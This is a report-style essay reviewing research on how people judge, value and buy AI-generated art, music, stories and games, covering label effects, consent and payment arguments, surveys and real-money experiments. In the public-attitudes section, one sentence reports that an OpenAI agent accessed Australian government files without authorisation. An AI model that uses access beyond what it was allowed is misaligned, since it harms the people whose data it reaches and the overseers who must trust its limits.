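The broadest evidence on visual art comes from *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier experiments. Telling people that AI was involved had a small negative effect on how they judged basic visual features (six studies) and on emotion and liking (27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on judgments about knowledge and meaning (26 studies). Dolan (2026) explains in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that this last group includes what the artist intended and how much skill the work took. By the usual convention in psychology, a small effect is about a fifth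 of a standard deviation and a moderate one about half. Knowing who made a picture therefore matters most when people judge the intention and skill behind it.

Results varied widely between the pooled studies. Online experiments showed a stronger bias than those in laboratories or galleries, so the averages may overstate the bias of visitors looking at a real picture. De Rooij also told Dolan that many of the experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, which can make people think of machines taking over, whereas artists usually use it as a material or tool.

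It is unclear how much that distinction helps. Raj and his colleagues found that readers penalised a story about as much when a person had written it with AI as when AI had written it alone. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, by contrast, participants valued art described as a human-AI collaboration less than human art but more than AI art. The medium may explain the difference, since people are used to artists working with elaborate tools but may expect writers to come up with the words themselves.

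The meta-analysis and Pew's survey also differ on age. Dolan reports that the bias was much weaker among younger participants, yet in Pew's survey adults under 30 were far more likely than older ones to say they would like an AI painting less. The pooled experiments had all come out by September 2024, and Pew's survey dates from June 2025, so younger people may have turned against AI art in between. Pew also asked people to predict their reaction, and young people may overestimate how much they would mind.

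Labeling a picture as AI-made can lower people's appreciation of it without changing their wider views of art or AI. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) studied 470 Americans. Some saw AI-generated art labeled as AI-made, while others saw the same art credited to an invented human artist. Those who believed AI had made it appreciated it less, but they did not think worse of art as a career or see AI as more of a threat.

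*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no clear penalty for AI authorship. In the experiment, 254 people read one of two very short stories by Anthropic's model Claude and rated it on a scale from 1 to 7. Readers who saw a human author's name gave an average of 4.72, and those who saw Claude's gave 4.52. The gap of about 4 percent is not far from the one that Raj and his colleagues found, but in a sample this small it could easily be chance. Readers who saw no author's name gave the lowest average, 4.37, which a simple penalty for AI authorship does not explain. Of the 300 people recruited, 14 percent could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author, although the line had appeared directly above the story.

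The same experiment gives the clearest evidence about effort. Readers who saw the human name estimated the story had taken 148 minutes to write, and those who saw Claude's estimated 6 minutes. In both groups, people who thought the story had taken longer enjoyed it more. Todasco and Cesare did not vary effort directly, so the enjoyment may have come first. Someone who likes a story may assume its author worked hard on it.

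### Why caring about origin need not be irrational

People rate AI work lower when it is labeled as AI-made, but without labels they often like it at least as much as human work. Much of the dislike therefore comes from knowing that AI made a work rather than from how it looks or sounds. Some critics take this as proof that the dislike is baseless.

The findings undermine the common complaint that AI work always looks or sounds worse. Anyone who objects only to the quality of the work should reconsider after picking an AI painting as a favourite. De Rooij's pooled studies also offer some evidence of bias. People judge the visual qualities of identical pictures less favourably when they think AI made them, and such a judgment can be wrong. *Defending humankind*, a set of four experiments with 1,708 people, traces the bias to a feeling that AI art threatens the special status of humans. PsyPost's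 *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* reports that in one of the four, only people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human showed the bias.

That last result is harder to interpret than it looks, because people can believe that creativity is uniquely human for different reasons. Some may believe it because the idea is flattering, and they would mark down the AI picture to protect their pride. Others may think that creating something requires having something to say, which is a defensible view about art that would also lead them to mark the picture down.

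A preference is open to criticism if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with the person's other preferences. A wish for human art doesn't have to do either. A widow who loses her wedding ring may not want an exact copy, because she wants the ring her husband gave her. Similarly, a listener who prefers Ines's recording to an AI-generated version may know that they sound the same. He is right that hers came out of a real bereavement and took more work. If his opinion of a song changes when he learns who made it, he isn't being inconsistent, because he cares about where the song came from.

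He can act on that preference only if he knows which recording is which, and many listeners do not. In Deezer's 2026 survey, most streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but the company's data showed that most people's did.

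## Consent and fairness: objections to how AI art is made and who pays for it

A listener who doesn't care whether a person sang a song may still object to how a company built the generator that made it. Suppose a company trained its music generator on a million recordings, including every album by a singer named Ines. She could complain that the company never asked her, that it never paid her, or that the hotel where she sang on Fridays now plays generated songs.

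Campaigners usually combine complaints about consent, compensation and displacement. The petition *Stand Up for Creative Rights in the Age of AI* objects that companies train AI on creative work without permission, pay nothing for it, and build products that could displace the people who made it. Someone who signs may hold one of these views or all of them.

### Permission, pay and lost work

An AI developer can get permission for everything it uses and still put artists out of work. If a studio replaces a camera crew with software from Moonvalley, which trains only on licensed data, the crew still loses the job. The licence money may also go to people other than those who lose work. *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech*, from Australia's recording industry association, ARIA, counts 27 deals between AI companies and the music industry. A record company that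 signs such a deal might share the money with its singers, but probably not with a guitarist who used to play on advertising jingles.

Suppose a university lab copies 50,000 paintings without asking, trains a model on them to study how brushwork changed over two centuries, and never releases the model. No painter loses a commission, so anyone who objects must be objecting to the lack of permission or payment. British copyright law already has an exception for non-commercial research (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). However, *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) describes a risk called "data laundering", in which publicly funded research ends up producing private profits. If a company later sold pictures made with the lab's model, painters could lose commissions.

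Payment and permission are also separate issues. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, points out that the Canadian government makes sure writers receive money for some uses that need no permission because the law treats them as fair dealing. Conversely, an artist can give permission without wanting money.

In practice, though, artists often get paid because they have the right to refuse. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the first copyright act, in 1710, gave authors control over who could reproduce their books, which let them license their work to publishers for money. Some people who demand consent may therefore want it mainly to get paid.

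Many artists also want credit. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that creative workers will give up some payment to have their names on their work.

### The argument from consent

The argument that training without permission wrongs artists has four premises:

1. People who make a work have a right to decide whether others may use it for profit.
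2. Training a commercial AI system on a work is one of the uses this right covers.
3. Artists don't give up the right by putting their work where anyone can see it.
4. Developers of many AI systems trained them on work whose makers had not agreed.

If all four are true, those developers wronged the makers, even if no artist lost a sale.

Kyi and colleagues trace the right to the philosopher John Locke, who held that people are entitled to the fruits of their labour. Hardly anyone thinks this right is unlimited. A critic may quote a novel in a hostile review, and a novelist can't forbid readers from learning to write dialogue by reading her work. So anyone who makes the consent argument has to show that training is more like adapting a novel for film than like reading it.

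OpenAI and other developers say they train on publicly available material. But a busker who plays in a public square has agreed to let passers-by listen, not to let an advertiser record him and use the music in a commercial. The case is harder when an artist years ago accepted website terms that turn out to allow AI training. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, doubt that such users fully understand what they agree to.

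Many artists cannot find out whether developers used their work without permission. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports on a survey of 13,574 members of a British society that collects royalties for writers. Seventy-seven percent did not know whether developers had trained AI on their work. Of those who knew that developers had, only 7 percent had given permission. The consent objection does not apply, however, to a developer that licenses everything it uses.

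Nearly 1,000 artists called training theft in a newspaper advertisement in early 2026, but the argument also doesn't depend on that label. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision Not Panic* accepts that AI may threaten artists' livelihoods but accuses the campaign of "reductionist rhetoric". IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* (2026) replies that critics who cared about independent artists would look for partnerships and deals, which doesn't settle whether the word "theft" fits. A painter whose picture a developer copies still has the picture, so the wrong, if there is one, is closer to putting someone's face on a billboard without asking.

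### Human artists learn from other people's work too

Ines learned to write songs by listening to other people's records, without asking the singers for permission. If she did nothing wrong, it is hard to see why a company would be wrong to train a generator on the same records.

This objection is especially awkward for fan artists, because they borrow other people's characters, usually without asking. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer American artists, about half of whom took part in fan communities. A fan artist who objects to AI training has to explain why her own borrowing is different. She might say that fan communities often share work without selling it, so contributors accept borrowing by other fans but not by a company with something to sell.

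Other replies to the objection concern scale, copying and competition. The petition contrasts the "learned influence" that has always been part of human creativity with "systematic, large-scale ingestion". Ines may hear a few thousand albums in her life, whereas Loakman and Lin describe developers collecting most of the available web. Although scale alone doesn't make an innocent act wrong (nobody objects to a library for owning too many books), it can undermine people's reasons for allowing the act. Musicians may put up with others learning from them because learning takes years and no single pupil takes much of their audience.

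A weaker reply is that a developer has to copy recordings to train on them, while Ines only had to listen. The difference matters in copyright law, but a web browser also copies a picture to display it, and few people think that wrongs the painter. Copying matters more if the developer used pirated files, or if the generator sometimes reproduces a recognisable song. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that American courts treat training, how the developer obtained its copies, and the effect on the market as separate issues.

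Competition is a better reason to treat AI training differently from human learning. A generator can produce unlimited substitutes for the songs its developer trained it on and offer them to the same listeners. Human pupils also compete with their teachers, but each can record only so many songs and has to earn a living, so they can't give their music away for long.

However, an artist who distinguishes training from human learning by pointing to competition has made her objection about consent depend on displacement. The lab with the unreleased model competes with nobody, so this argument gives her no grounds to object to it. If she still objects, she needs another way to distinguish the two. The best one may be that most singers release records because they want people to hear them, and Ines did what they had hoped someone would do when she learned from their songs. Lovato, Zimmerman and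 Karson (2025) make a similar point in *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness*. They argue that many artists want others to use their work, and are hurt because developers violate the values that led them to share it.

### What artists say

In a 2024 study, Lovato and colleagues surveyed 459 self-described artists. Eighty percent said developers should have to disclose in detail which images they train on. Respondents were split on who should own AI-generated pictures. Forty-one percent said the artists whose work the pictures draw on, 39 percent said the person using the system, and 27 percent said its developer. Some must have agreed with more than one of these.

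Half the artists said they didn't need to be paid for AI training on their art but cared about who profited, so neither payment nor a promise to protect jobs would satisfy them. The most common answer, chosen by 23 percent, was that they did not need to profit but did not want for-profit companies to profit from their art.

*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2026) reanalyses the answers of 252 practising American artists from the same survey. The researchers found 137 different combinations of views, and only 18 people held the most common one. Those 18 considered AI both a threat to art workers and a positive development, wanted developers to disclose their training data, thought artists should own the output, and would donate their own work for training. The researchers also compared the artists' answers with news stories, podcasts, research papers and legal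 filings. They found that public discussion tended to reduce many different positions on ownership and usefulness to a debate about authenticity, so someone who follows it could easily think artists are objecting on grounds of taste when they are objecting to the lack of permission.

The British writers would also accept AI training under certain conditions. Ninety-six percent wanted fair compensation, 91 percent wanted to be asked for permission, and 87 percent wanted credit. About 81 percent would welcome a collective licence.

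The most recent survey found much stronger hostility. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe, between October 2025 and January 2026. Of all respondents, 99 percent disliked generative AI, 92 percent disliked it strongly, and 85 percent never used it in their work. Many could not avoid it, though, and 45 percent encountered AI-generated images in their practice every day.

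Eighty percent of the artists surveyed believed they were competing with generative AI. Ninety percent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 75 percent said it had made their jobs or client base less secure. Fifty-four percent said it had lowered their income, while 43 percent reported no clear effect on income. These figures reflect the artists' own judgements about causes, not measurements of lost sales or jobs.

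These findings don't show that artists turned against AI between 2024 and 2026, even though 45 percent of the artists Lovato and colleagues studied had called it a positive development. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, found most participants through online communities, starting with other artists in the same social network. The invitation said the study was about AI's effects on the workplace, which probably attracted people with grievances. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to speak for all professional artists. But they checked most participants' portfolios or other proof of their work, so the survey is good evidence that many working artists feel this way.

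### What the public says about permission and pay

Polls of the public find large majorities in favour of requiring permission and payment, but most of these polls were commissioned by groups with a stake in the result. In October 2026, RedBridge surveyed 1,524 Australians for ARIA. Seventy-eight percent would keep the rule that AI companies need permission to use Australian creative work, even if some companies then chose not to train their models in Australia, while 9 percent would change it.

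Respondents may have been reacting partly to AI companies in general. In the same poll, 68 percent said they trusted those companies less after an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government files without authorisation.

In a YouGov poll of 2,221 adults in Britain for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 67 percent said AI companies should have to pay creators for the work they have used, and 9 percent said they should not, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. In the United States, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' groups, commissioned a poll of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, and 87 percent agreed that developers should get permission before training for-profit models on creative work, according to Hot Air's *Overwhelming Majority of Trump Voters Back AI Guardrails* (2025).

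Government consultations are a poorer guide to public attitudes, because people with no strong views on the subject rarely respond. Booth (2025), in *Artists secure sweeping support for tougher curbs on AI firms*, reports that 95 percent of more than 10,000 respondents to a British consultation wanted either compulsory licensing or no change to copyright law.

Loakman and Lin had no such sponsor, but their sample was small and mostly European, and they found many respondents through university mailing lists and social media. Of 212 members of the public, 90 percent opposed letting companies train on copyrighted work without explicit consent, and 4 percent were in favour. Among 76 AI researchers and developers, whose work would become slower and more expensive if consent were required, 64 percent were opposed and 31 percent in favour.

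Pollsters rarely ask separately about training and replacement, but Talbot Mills Research (2026) did in a January 2026 survey of 2,010 Australians, reported in *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright*. Seventy-two percent were concerned about copyright issues arising from AI training, and 74 percent were concerned that AI content would replace the work of musicians and artists. Many respondents must have had both concerns.

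Talbot Mills also ran focus groups, which suggest that some people who support requiring permission mainly want artists to be paid. When participants discussed several ways of handling training, all six groups favoured having AI companies pay a capped fee, modelled on radio, that would be shared among artists. Participants also had practical doubts, and one wondered whether creators would get "like, one cent". Schemes of this kind usually don't let each artist refuse, yet in ARIA's poll, 74 percent said creators should have the right to decide whether developers train on their work. Focus groups are too small to show how many Australians would accept the fee instead, but a poll that offered both options could.

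Many people have only a vague idea of how often AI companies ask permission to use someone's material. In an older YouGov poll of Americans, 28 percent thought the companies rarely or never ask, and 22 percent thought they always or usually do.

### What people think after learning how a generator works

If many people know little about how image generators are trained, learning about it might change their minds. *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* (Bara, 2026) reports three experiments with 100 participants each. In one, participants looked at 40 AI-generated pictures in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half the participants also read a short text explaining that a developer trains the system on a large set of art images and descriptions, such as artists' names, and that the system then makes new images from prompts.

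Participants who read the text found the pictures no less attractive but less morally acceptable, especially when someone stood to gain money or acclaim from them. In another experiment, Bara and her colleagues told participants that some of the art had sold, won praise or appeared in exhibitions. This did not make the art more acceptable to those who knew how the system worked.

The text did not mention permission or payment, so it isn't clear what bothered people. They may have guessed that nobody had asked the artists, or disliked the imitation of a named painter. Sorolla died in 1923, so he was not losing commissions.

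The finding about attractiveness doesn't necessarily conflict with experiments in which an AI label lowered people's ratings. Bara's moral questions mentioned AI, so participants who didn't read the text also had reason to think AI had made the pictures. The text mainly added information about training. With only about 50 people in each group, Bara's experiment could also have missed a small drop in how much people liked the pictures.

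In the third experiment, people with no extra information quickly matched AI and human paintings with words such as "good" and "bad", and showed no strong automatic preference for either kind of painting. Bara concludes that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time. The experiments fit that idea but don't establish it, because nobody followed the same people for longer than a session.

### Why these objections predict support for rules better than taste

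A generator can make an attractive picture whether or not its developer asked artists for permission or paid them. Someone choosing a print for her kitchen can't tell from the picture whether the developer did either, so objections about consent and payment give her no reason to find it ugly.

A viewer couldn't tell from an "AI-generated" label whether a film was made with licensed data or pirated films. The label would be more useful to someone worried about AI displacing artists, who could then choose a human artist's work.

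People can act on objections to AI training more easily when they choose a tool, because they can find out how its developer trained it. One illustrator in Jiang and colleagues' survey tried the image generators NightCafe and Midjourney, then stopped using them after learning that they used art without permission. Novice artists in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) also linked their willingness to use AI features to whether artists had given permission and been paid, and wanted to see where the training data came from.

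People who object to how AI is trained sometimes use it anyway. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 90 percent of the public opposed training without consent and more than half used chatbots, so at least 40 percent did both. They may have wanted developers to ask permission but still wanted to use the product.

A law that requires permission avoids the shopper's problem because it applies to the developer, who can find out what is in the training data. Voters can support it without being able to recognise AI pictures, and their objection is directly relevant to that decision, unlike the choice between two prints. In ARIA's poll, 52 percent said they would be more likely to support a party that keeps the permission requirement, and 14 percent said less likely. These are only stated intentions, and copyright decides few elections.

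Satisfying these objections wouldn't necessarily make people like AI art. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* points out that concerns about appropriation, lost jobs and copyright don't explain all public reactions. For example, a listener who wants a song to draw on a person's life will still want that even if the AI developer has paid every singer.

AI art can sell despite widespread objection. When Christie's auctioned a collection of AI-generated art in New York in early 2025, more than 6,000 artists protested that developers had trained the systems on copyrighted images without consent. The collection sold for more than $700,000, above the auction house's estimates. The auction needed only a few willing bidders, who were probably not among the protesters.

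## Whether objections change what people will pay

People can tell a pollster that AI art is unacceptable without spending anything. Some surveys try to get closer to behaviour by asking whether people would pay more for human work, but the answers vary widely. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, but most respondents in the Russian poll by KION Music and Hi-Tech Mail said they would not. Nobody in either survey had to pay, so the answers may be a poor guide to what respondents would actually spend.

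A few researchers have sold people stories, computer games and pictures for real money, telling some buyers that a human made them and others that AI did. If objections to AI affect spending, buyers who are told AI made the work should offer less.

### Why people overstate what they would pay

Hypothetical bias is people's tendency to name a higher price when they won't have to pay it than when they will. It can affect even honest answers. Someone who imagines buying a $40 print from a local painter may picture it on the wall without considering what else the $40 could buy. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, cite two meta-analyses that document the difference between hypothetical and real valuations.

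Hypothetical bias alone wouldn't necessarily distort a comparison between human and AI work. If people exaggerated both prices by a third, the percentage premium for the human print would stay the same. Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the speaker look good, is more likely to create a false premium, because offering extra for a struggling illustrator's work sounds generous in a way that offering extra for a machine's does not.

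Both biases could affect experiments in which people only say what they would do. PsyPost reports that participants in *Defending humankind* said they were less likely to buy a poster when the label credited AI. Rotterdam School of Management describes a student's experiment in which people were willing to pay less for the same artwork when it was labelled as AI-generated than when it had no label.

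### The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method

Real money doesn't guarantee honest answers either. Suppose Dana has read half a story and would give up at most 20 cents to read the rest. If a researcher promises to charge her whatever price she names, she has a reason to name 5 cents. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a method that removes this reason by letting chance set the price:

1. Dana receives a bonus of 50 cents and names the most she would give up to read the ending.
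2. A computer draws a price at random between 0 and 50 cents.
3. If the price is no higher than the amount she named, she pays the price drawn, not the amount she named, and reads the ending.
4. If the price is higher, she keeps the whole bonus and doesn't read the ending.

Dana does best by naming 20 cents. If she names 35 to seem supportive and the computer draws 30, she has to pay 30 cents for something worth 20 to her. If she names 10 hoping for a bargain and the computer draws 15, she misses an ending she would gladly have bought for 15. Naming less can't make the ending cheaper, because the computer sets the price.

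If every price is equally likely, Dana gains an average of 4 cents by naming 20, 1.75 cents by naming 35, and 3 cents by naming 10. In general, if the ending is worth *v* cents to her and she names *s*, her average gain is (*vs* − *s*²/2)/50, which is highest when *s* equals *v*. Misstating her value reduces her average gain by (*s* − *v*)²/100 cents.

Under this method, large exaggerations cost much more than small ones. Overstating by 15 cents costs Dana 2.25 cents on average, while overstating by 5 cents costs 0.25 cents. So people can still show a little support for a human writer at almost no cost. They also have to understand the rules, so Abel and Johnson gave their participants two worked examples.

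### One story under two labels

In December 2024, Abel and Johnson recruited 654 Americans through Prolific. They gave everyone a short biography of Jason Brown, an acclaimed fiction writer, and said the unpublished story that followed was representative of his writing. OpenAI's GPT-4 had actually written the story after summarising Brown's style. The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT had written it and told the other half nothing more, leaving them to assume that Brown had.

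The story is about a professor who is struggling to finish a novel when a student emails him about using AI to get ideas for a fiction assignment. The researchers stopped the story as he began his reply. They then asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, from zero to six, they would spend typing out a text for it. Participants knew that chance would decide whether reading the ending required money or typing. The requirement turned out to be one minute of typing, and the 542 people who had offered at least that much read the ending.

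Participants rated the story lower if they thought AI had written it. With the AI label, agreement that the narrator sounded authentic fell from 6.9 to 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and agreement that the story deserved to appear in a top literary journal fell from 4.6 to 3.8. The seven ratings combined fell by 0.28 standard deviations.

The label made almost no difference to how much money or time people would give up for the ending. They offered an average of 18.0 cents if they thought Brown had written it and 17.8 cents if they thought AI had. Both groups offered about 2.3 minutes of typing. The AI group spent about 4 seconds less reading the first part than the other group, which averaged 162 seconds.

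Abel and Johnson also asked participants whether they would have offered a different amount if the author had been AI rather than human, or vice versa. 61.9 percent said no, 36.6 percent said they would pay more for human writing, and 1.5 percent said they would pay more for AI writing. Of those who would pay more for human writing, 81 percent said it was more meaningful and 64 percent said they cared about writers' livelihoods. This group rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it was labeled as AI-written and spent slightly less time reading it, but the label made almost no difference to their offers either.

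These readers may have been sincere. They judged the AI-labelled story more harshly, as people who value human writing would, but didn't lower their offers to match, perhaps without realizing it.

However, the experiment could have missed a modest discount for AI writing. The margin of error on the 0.2-cent difference is about 2.5 cents either way, so the label might have cut offers by nearly 3 cents, or about 15 percent. Across the sample, readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. At that rate, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in the ratings would lower offers by only about 1.3 cents, too little for the experiment to detect. The result is even less certain for the people who said they would pay more for human writing, because there were only about 240 of them.

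The AI group had also read about Brown's career and been promised a story representative of his writing. Some may have valued it as an imitation of Brown, and would have offered less for an AI story unconnected to a real author.

### Games designed with and without people

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in computer games. In the first of their three studies, 296 Americans each designed three games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits software. They started from plain black-and-white games, such as one with falling blocks, and had three rounds of changes for each. For other games, a language model sent the same agent a single message with its own ideas. In the second study, 180 people with creative jobs, including game developers and graphic designers, designed games the same way the first group had.

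The first group then acted as buyers, as did another 549 people in the third study. Buyers could play a plain game for free or pay up to a dollar to play a redesigned version for at least a minute. The researchers set prices by the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method and deducted them from buyers' bonuses. They told some buyers whether each game was designed by a person working with AI or by an AI on its own, and didn't tell the others how any particular game was designed.

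The amateur designers expected their games to fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals expected 17 cents more. But buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. In the third study, the professionals' games also fetched less than the AI's, and buyers rated the AI's games as more creative.

Revealing the designer hardly changed the offers. Across the studies combined, buyers who didn't know who had designed the games offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's, and buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more. Buyers did notice the labels, and those in the third study correctly recalled them for 92.8 percent of the games. Buyers without labels hadn't worked out who designed the games. On average, they put the chance that a human had designed a game at 59 percent for the AI's games and 58 percent for the human-designed ones.

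The third study also tested whether people would pay more to support a human designer. Abel and Johnson's experiment could not test this well, because readers who cared about writers' livelihoods had no obvious way to help Brown by giving up part of a bonus. Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers that the designer would receive whatever amount they named, and told others that their answer would not affect the designer's pay. What buyers were told made no detectable difference.

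If all prices between zero and a dollar were equally likely, a buyer who overstated her price could have given the designer an extra 20 cents at an average cost to herself of only 2 cents. Few buyers may have worked this out, but they knew that a higher offer would mean more money for the designer, and the researchers found no sign that this made them more generous.

These results are less informative about work that people make without AI. In the games labelled as human-designed, an AI had written all the changes to the code. Amateurs typed an average of 60 words of instructions per game, and professionals 89. By this report's definition, many of the games were probably AI-generated, so buyers were deciding whether to pay extra for a few sentences of human direction. Someone who declined could still pay more for a game that an artist had drawn by hand. People also probably don't look for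 much contact with a designer when they play a falling-block game for a minute.

Conlon and Schwardmann's figures imply a margin of error of about six cents either way for the effect of the labels, so buyers might have been willing to pay several cents more for human design. The two experiments are evidence against a large premium for human work, but neither shows that the premium is zero.

### What cheap, private purchases leave out

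Small stakes can hide a preference for human work if people don't bother to think about a few cents, but they also make that preference easier to act on. A reader could have paid 20 percent more for Brown's ending by giving up less than 4 cents. If she wouldn't do that to favour a human writer, she seems unlikely to give up $4 when buying a novel. An original painting is different because the buyer gets a unique object that the artist touched, may live with it for decades, and can resell it. Conlon and Schwardmann also doubt how far their results apply to markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

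Abel and Johnson's readers made their offers in private. Outside an experiment, people hang pictures where guests can see them and tell friends which musicians they support, and Abel and Johnson note that some may pay extra to show their values in public. Wanting to look good biases a survey if it makes people exaggerate, but a local painter still earns money when someone buys her work for that reason.

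The readers were also halfway through the story when they made their offers, so even someone who disliked AI writing might have wanted to know what the professor would do. In a bookshop, that person would see the label before reading anything and might never open the book. The time participants spent reading doesn't show whether the label would put buyers off, because they had joined a paid study and had to spend at least 30 seconds on the story.

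Experiments with music support the idea that a label matters more before people hear a work. According to *Liking Without Endorsing*, people expect less of AI-generated music, but its origin affects their judgments of quality less once they have heard it. A label can still matter after people have experienced a work, though. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an image lower after learning that AI had made it than they had before.

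Finally, nobody in either experiment chose between two labelled stories side by side, where even a tiny preference can decide a sale. Suppose every reader would pay one cent more for a human-written thriller than for an equally good AI-written one. If both cost $3, everyone would buy the human one, but they would all switch if the AI one dropped to $2.98. Neither experiment could have detected a preference that small, so we can't use them to predict which book would sell better at the same price. But such a small preference wouldn't protect human writers for long against competitors who can produce books almost for free.

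### Experiments in which the AI label lowers the price

Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, found that people were willing to pay less for music when they knew AI had made it. Their largest experiment on labels involved 1,248 German-speaking people who regularly listened to pop or electronic dance music. Some heard human-made songs and others AI-generated ones, with or without being told which. Listeners generally couldn't tell the difference. When they weren't told, they slightly preferred the AI songs and valued them as highly as the human-made ones. Knowing that AI had made the songs lowered both their appreciation and what they were willing to pay.

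Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop, according to the same researchers' article *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026). In an earlier experiment, they found that an AI label didn't lower ratings of electronic dance music, with or without vocals, so vocals don't seem to explain the difference between the genres. Pop fans may care more about the singer as a person, while dance fans are used to producers who build tracks on computers.

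This is a reason not to generalize from Abel and Johnson's story to all art. Compared with a reader who wants to find out how a story ends, a pop fan who pays to hear a song again is buying something closer to an ongoing relationship with a performer. It is unclear from the article whether listeners were spending real money. If they weren't, hypothetical bias and social desirability could account for some of the drop.

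*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports the largest difference. In the last of its six experiments, an AI label lowered a painting's estimated monetary value by 62 percent. But people may be willing to pay more or less for a painting than they think it is worth. Participants also thought the AI painting had taken 77 percent less time to make, and they may have expected it to be cheap for that reason.

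The earlier experiments in that series show why side-by-side comparison matters. In the first, each participant rated 14 pictures labelled human-made and 14 labelled AI-made, and gave the AI-labelled ones lower marks on every quality, including colour and complexity. In the second, each participant saw pictures under only one condition, such as all labelled AI-made or all unlabelled. Most of the differences in aesthetic ratings disappeared, although people still judged the AI-labelled pictures less skilful and less expensive. Columbia Business School reports that people valued a human-labelled work more only when they saw it alongside AI-labelled art.

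A gallery that displayed clearly labeled human and AI pictures together might therefore find a larger premium than Abel and Johnson could. But nobody in the six experiments had to buy a picture, and auctions with real money have produced a different result. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) planned laboratory auctions of human and AI artworks that people couldn't reliably tell apart. The title of their 2025 paper on the experiment describes the finding as "consumer indifference between human and AI production".

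Despite that finding, the researchers predicted lower bids for AI work in a larger follow-up. Its plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), describes auctions of art prints and of mugs printed with haiku, in groups of four people who can each bid up to £12. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. As in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, people do best by bidding their true value, because their bid affects whether they buy but not the price they pay. The stakes are higher than in the experiments with stories and games, and the winner gets an object to keep. But each person sees only human-made items or only AI-made ones, so the auctions don't reproduce a choice between the two.

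*Generative AI and Artists* (2024) presents evidence that people are willing to pay more for products with AI images when the prompt names an artist. The name changes how the image looks as well as its origin, so buyers may simply like the style. If so, part of what makes a well-known illustrator's work valuable is a style that a generator can imitate without her being paid.

Human art may be harder to replace when it is a gift. Abel and Johnson compare human writing with handmade goods, which cost more than machine-made ones even when they work equally well. A woman who gives her sister a drawing may want to say who drew it and why she chose that artist, and she would have less to say about a generated picture. None of the experiments with real money involved gifts or buyers who knew the artist. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that familiarity between a buyer and a designer might create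 a preference for human work that a label alone does not. Their buyers knew only that another participant had designed the game, whereas someone who buys a print from an illustrator she has followed for years knows whom she is supporting.

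## What consumers take up: listings, sales and streams

News reports about the spread of AI-generated art often count uploads, which measure supply. Plays, purchases and bookmarks are better evidence of uptake, but it is easy to compare them with the wrong baseline.

### Uploads compared with streams and sales

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days, they make up more than half of all tracks delivered to the service, a share they first reached in July, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026). Yet they account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

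Software probably generated most of those streams. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Streaming services divide money among rights holders according to how often their tracks play, so a fraudster can make money by uploading thousands of tracks and having software play them. Deezer pays no royalties on the fake streams it detects. If 85 percent of today's AI streams were also fraudulent, genuine streams of AI tracks would make up 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

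Even so, comparing uploads with streams is unfair to AI music. The uploads are all new, while the streams include decades of older recordings, and most new songs by human musicians also find few listeners. It would be fairer to compare AI and human tracks uploaded in the same month.

The age of the tracks alone cannot explain the gap on Deezer between AI music's share of uploads and its share of streams. If half of recent uploads were AI-generated and people liked them as much as human tracks of the same age, all recent uploads together would account for less than 1 percent of streams. That is hard to believe of a service that carries every week's new hits. Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, which may explain part of the gap. The figures also cover only fully AI-generated music because, as Terroy reports, AI-assisted tracks are harder to detect.

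The age of the catalogue matters more at CGTrader, a marketplace for the 3D models that designers use in games, films and architectural drawings. According to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), 17.6 percent of the models uploaded between June 2025 and May 2026 were AI-generated. These models made up 2.6 percent of purchases and 1.1 percent of revenue.

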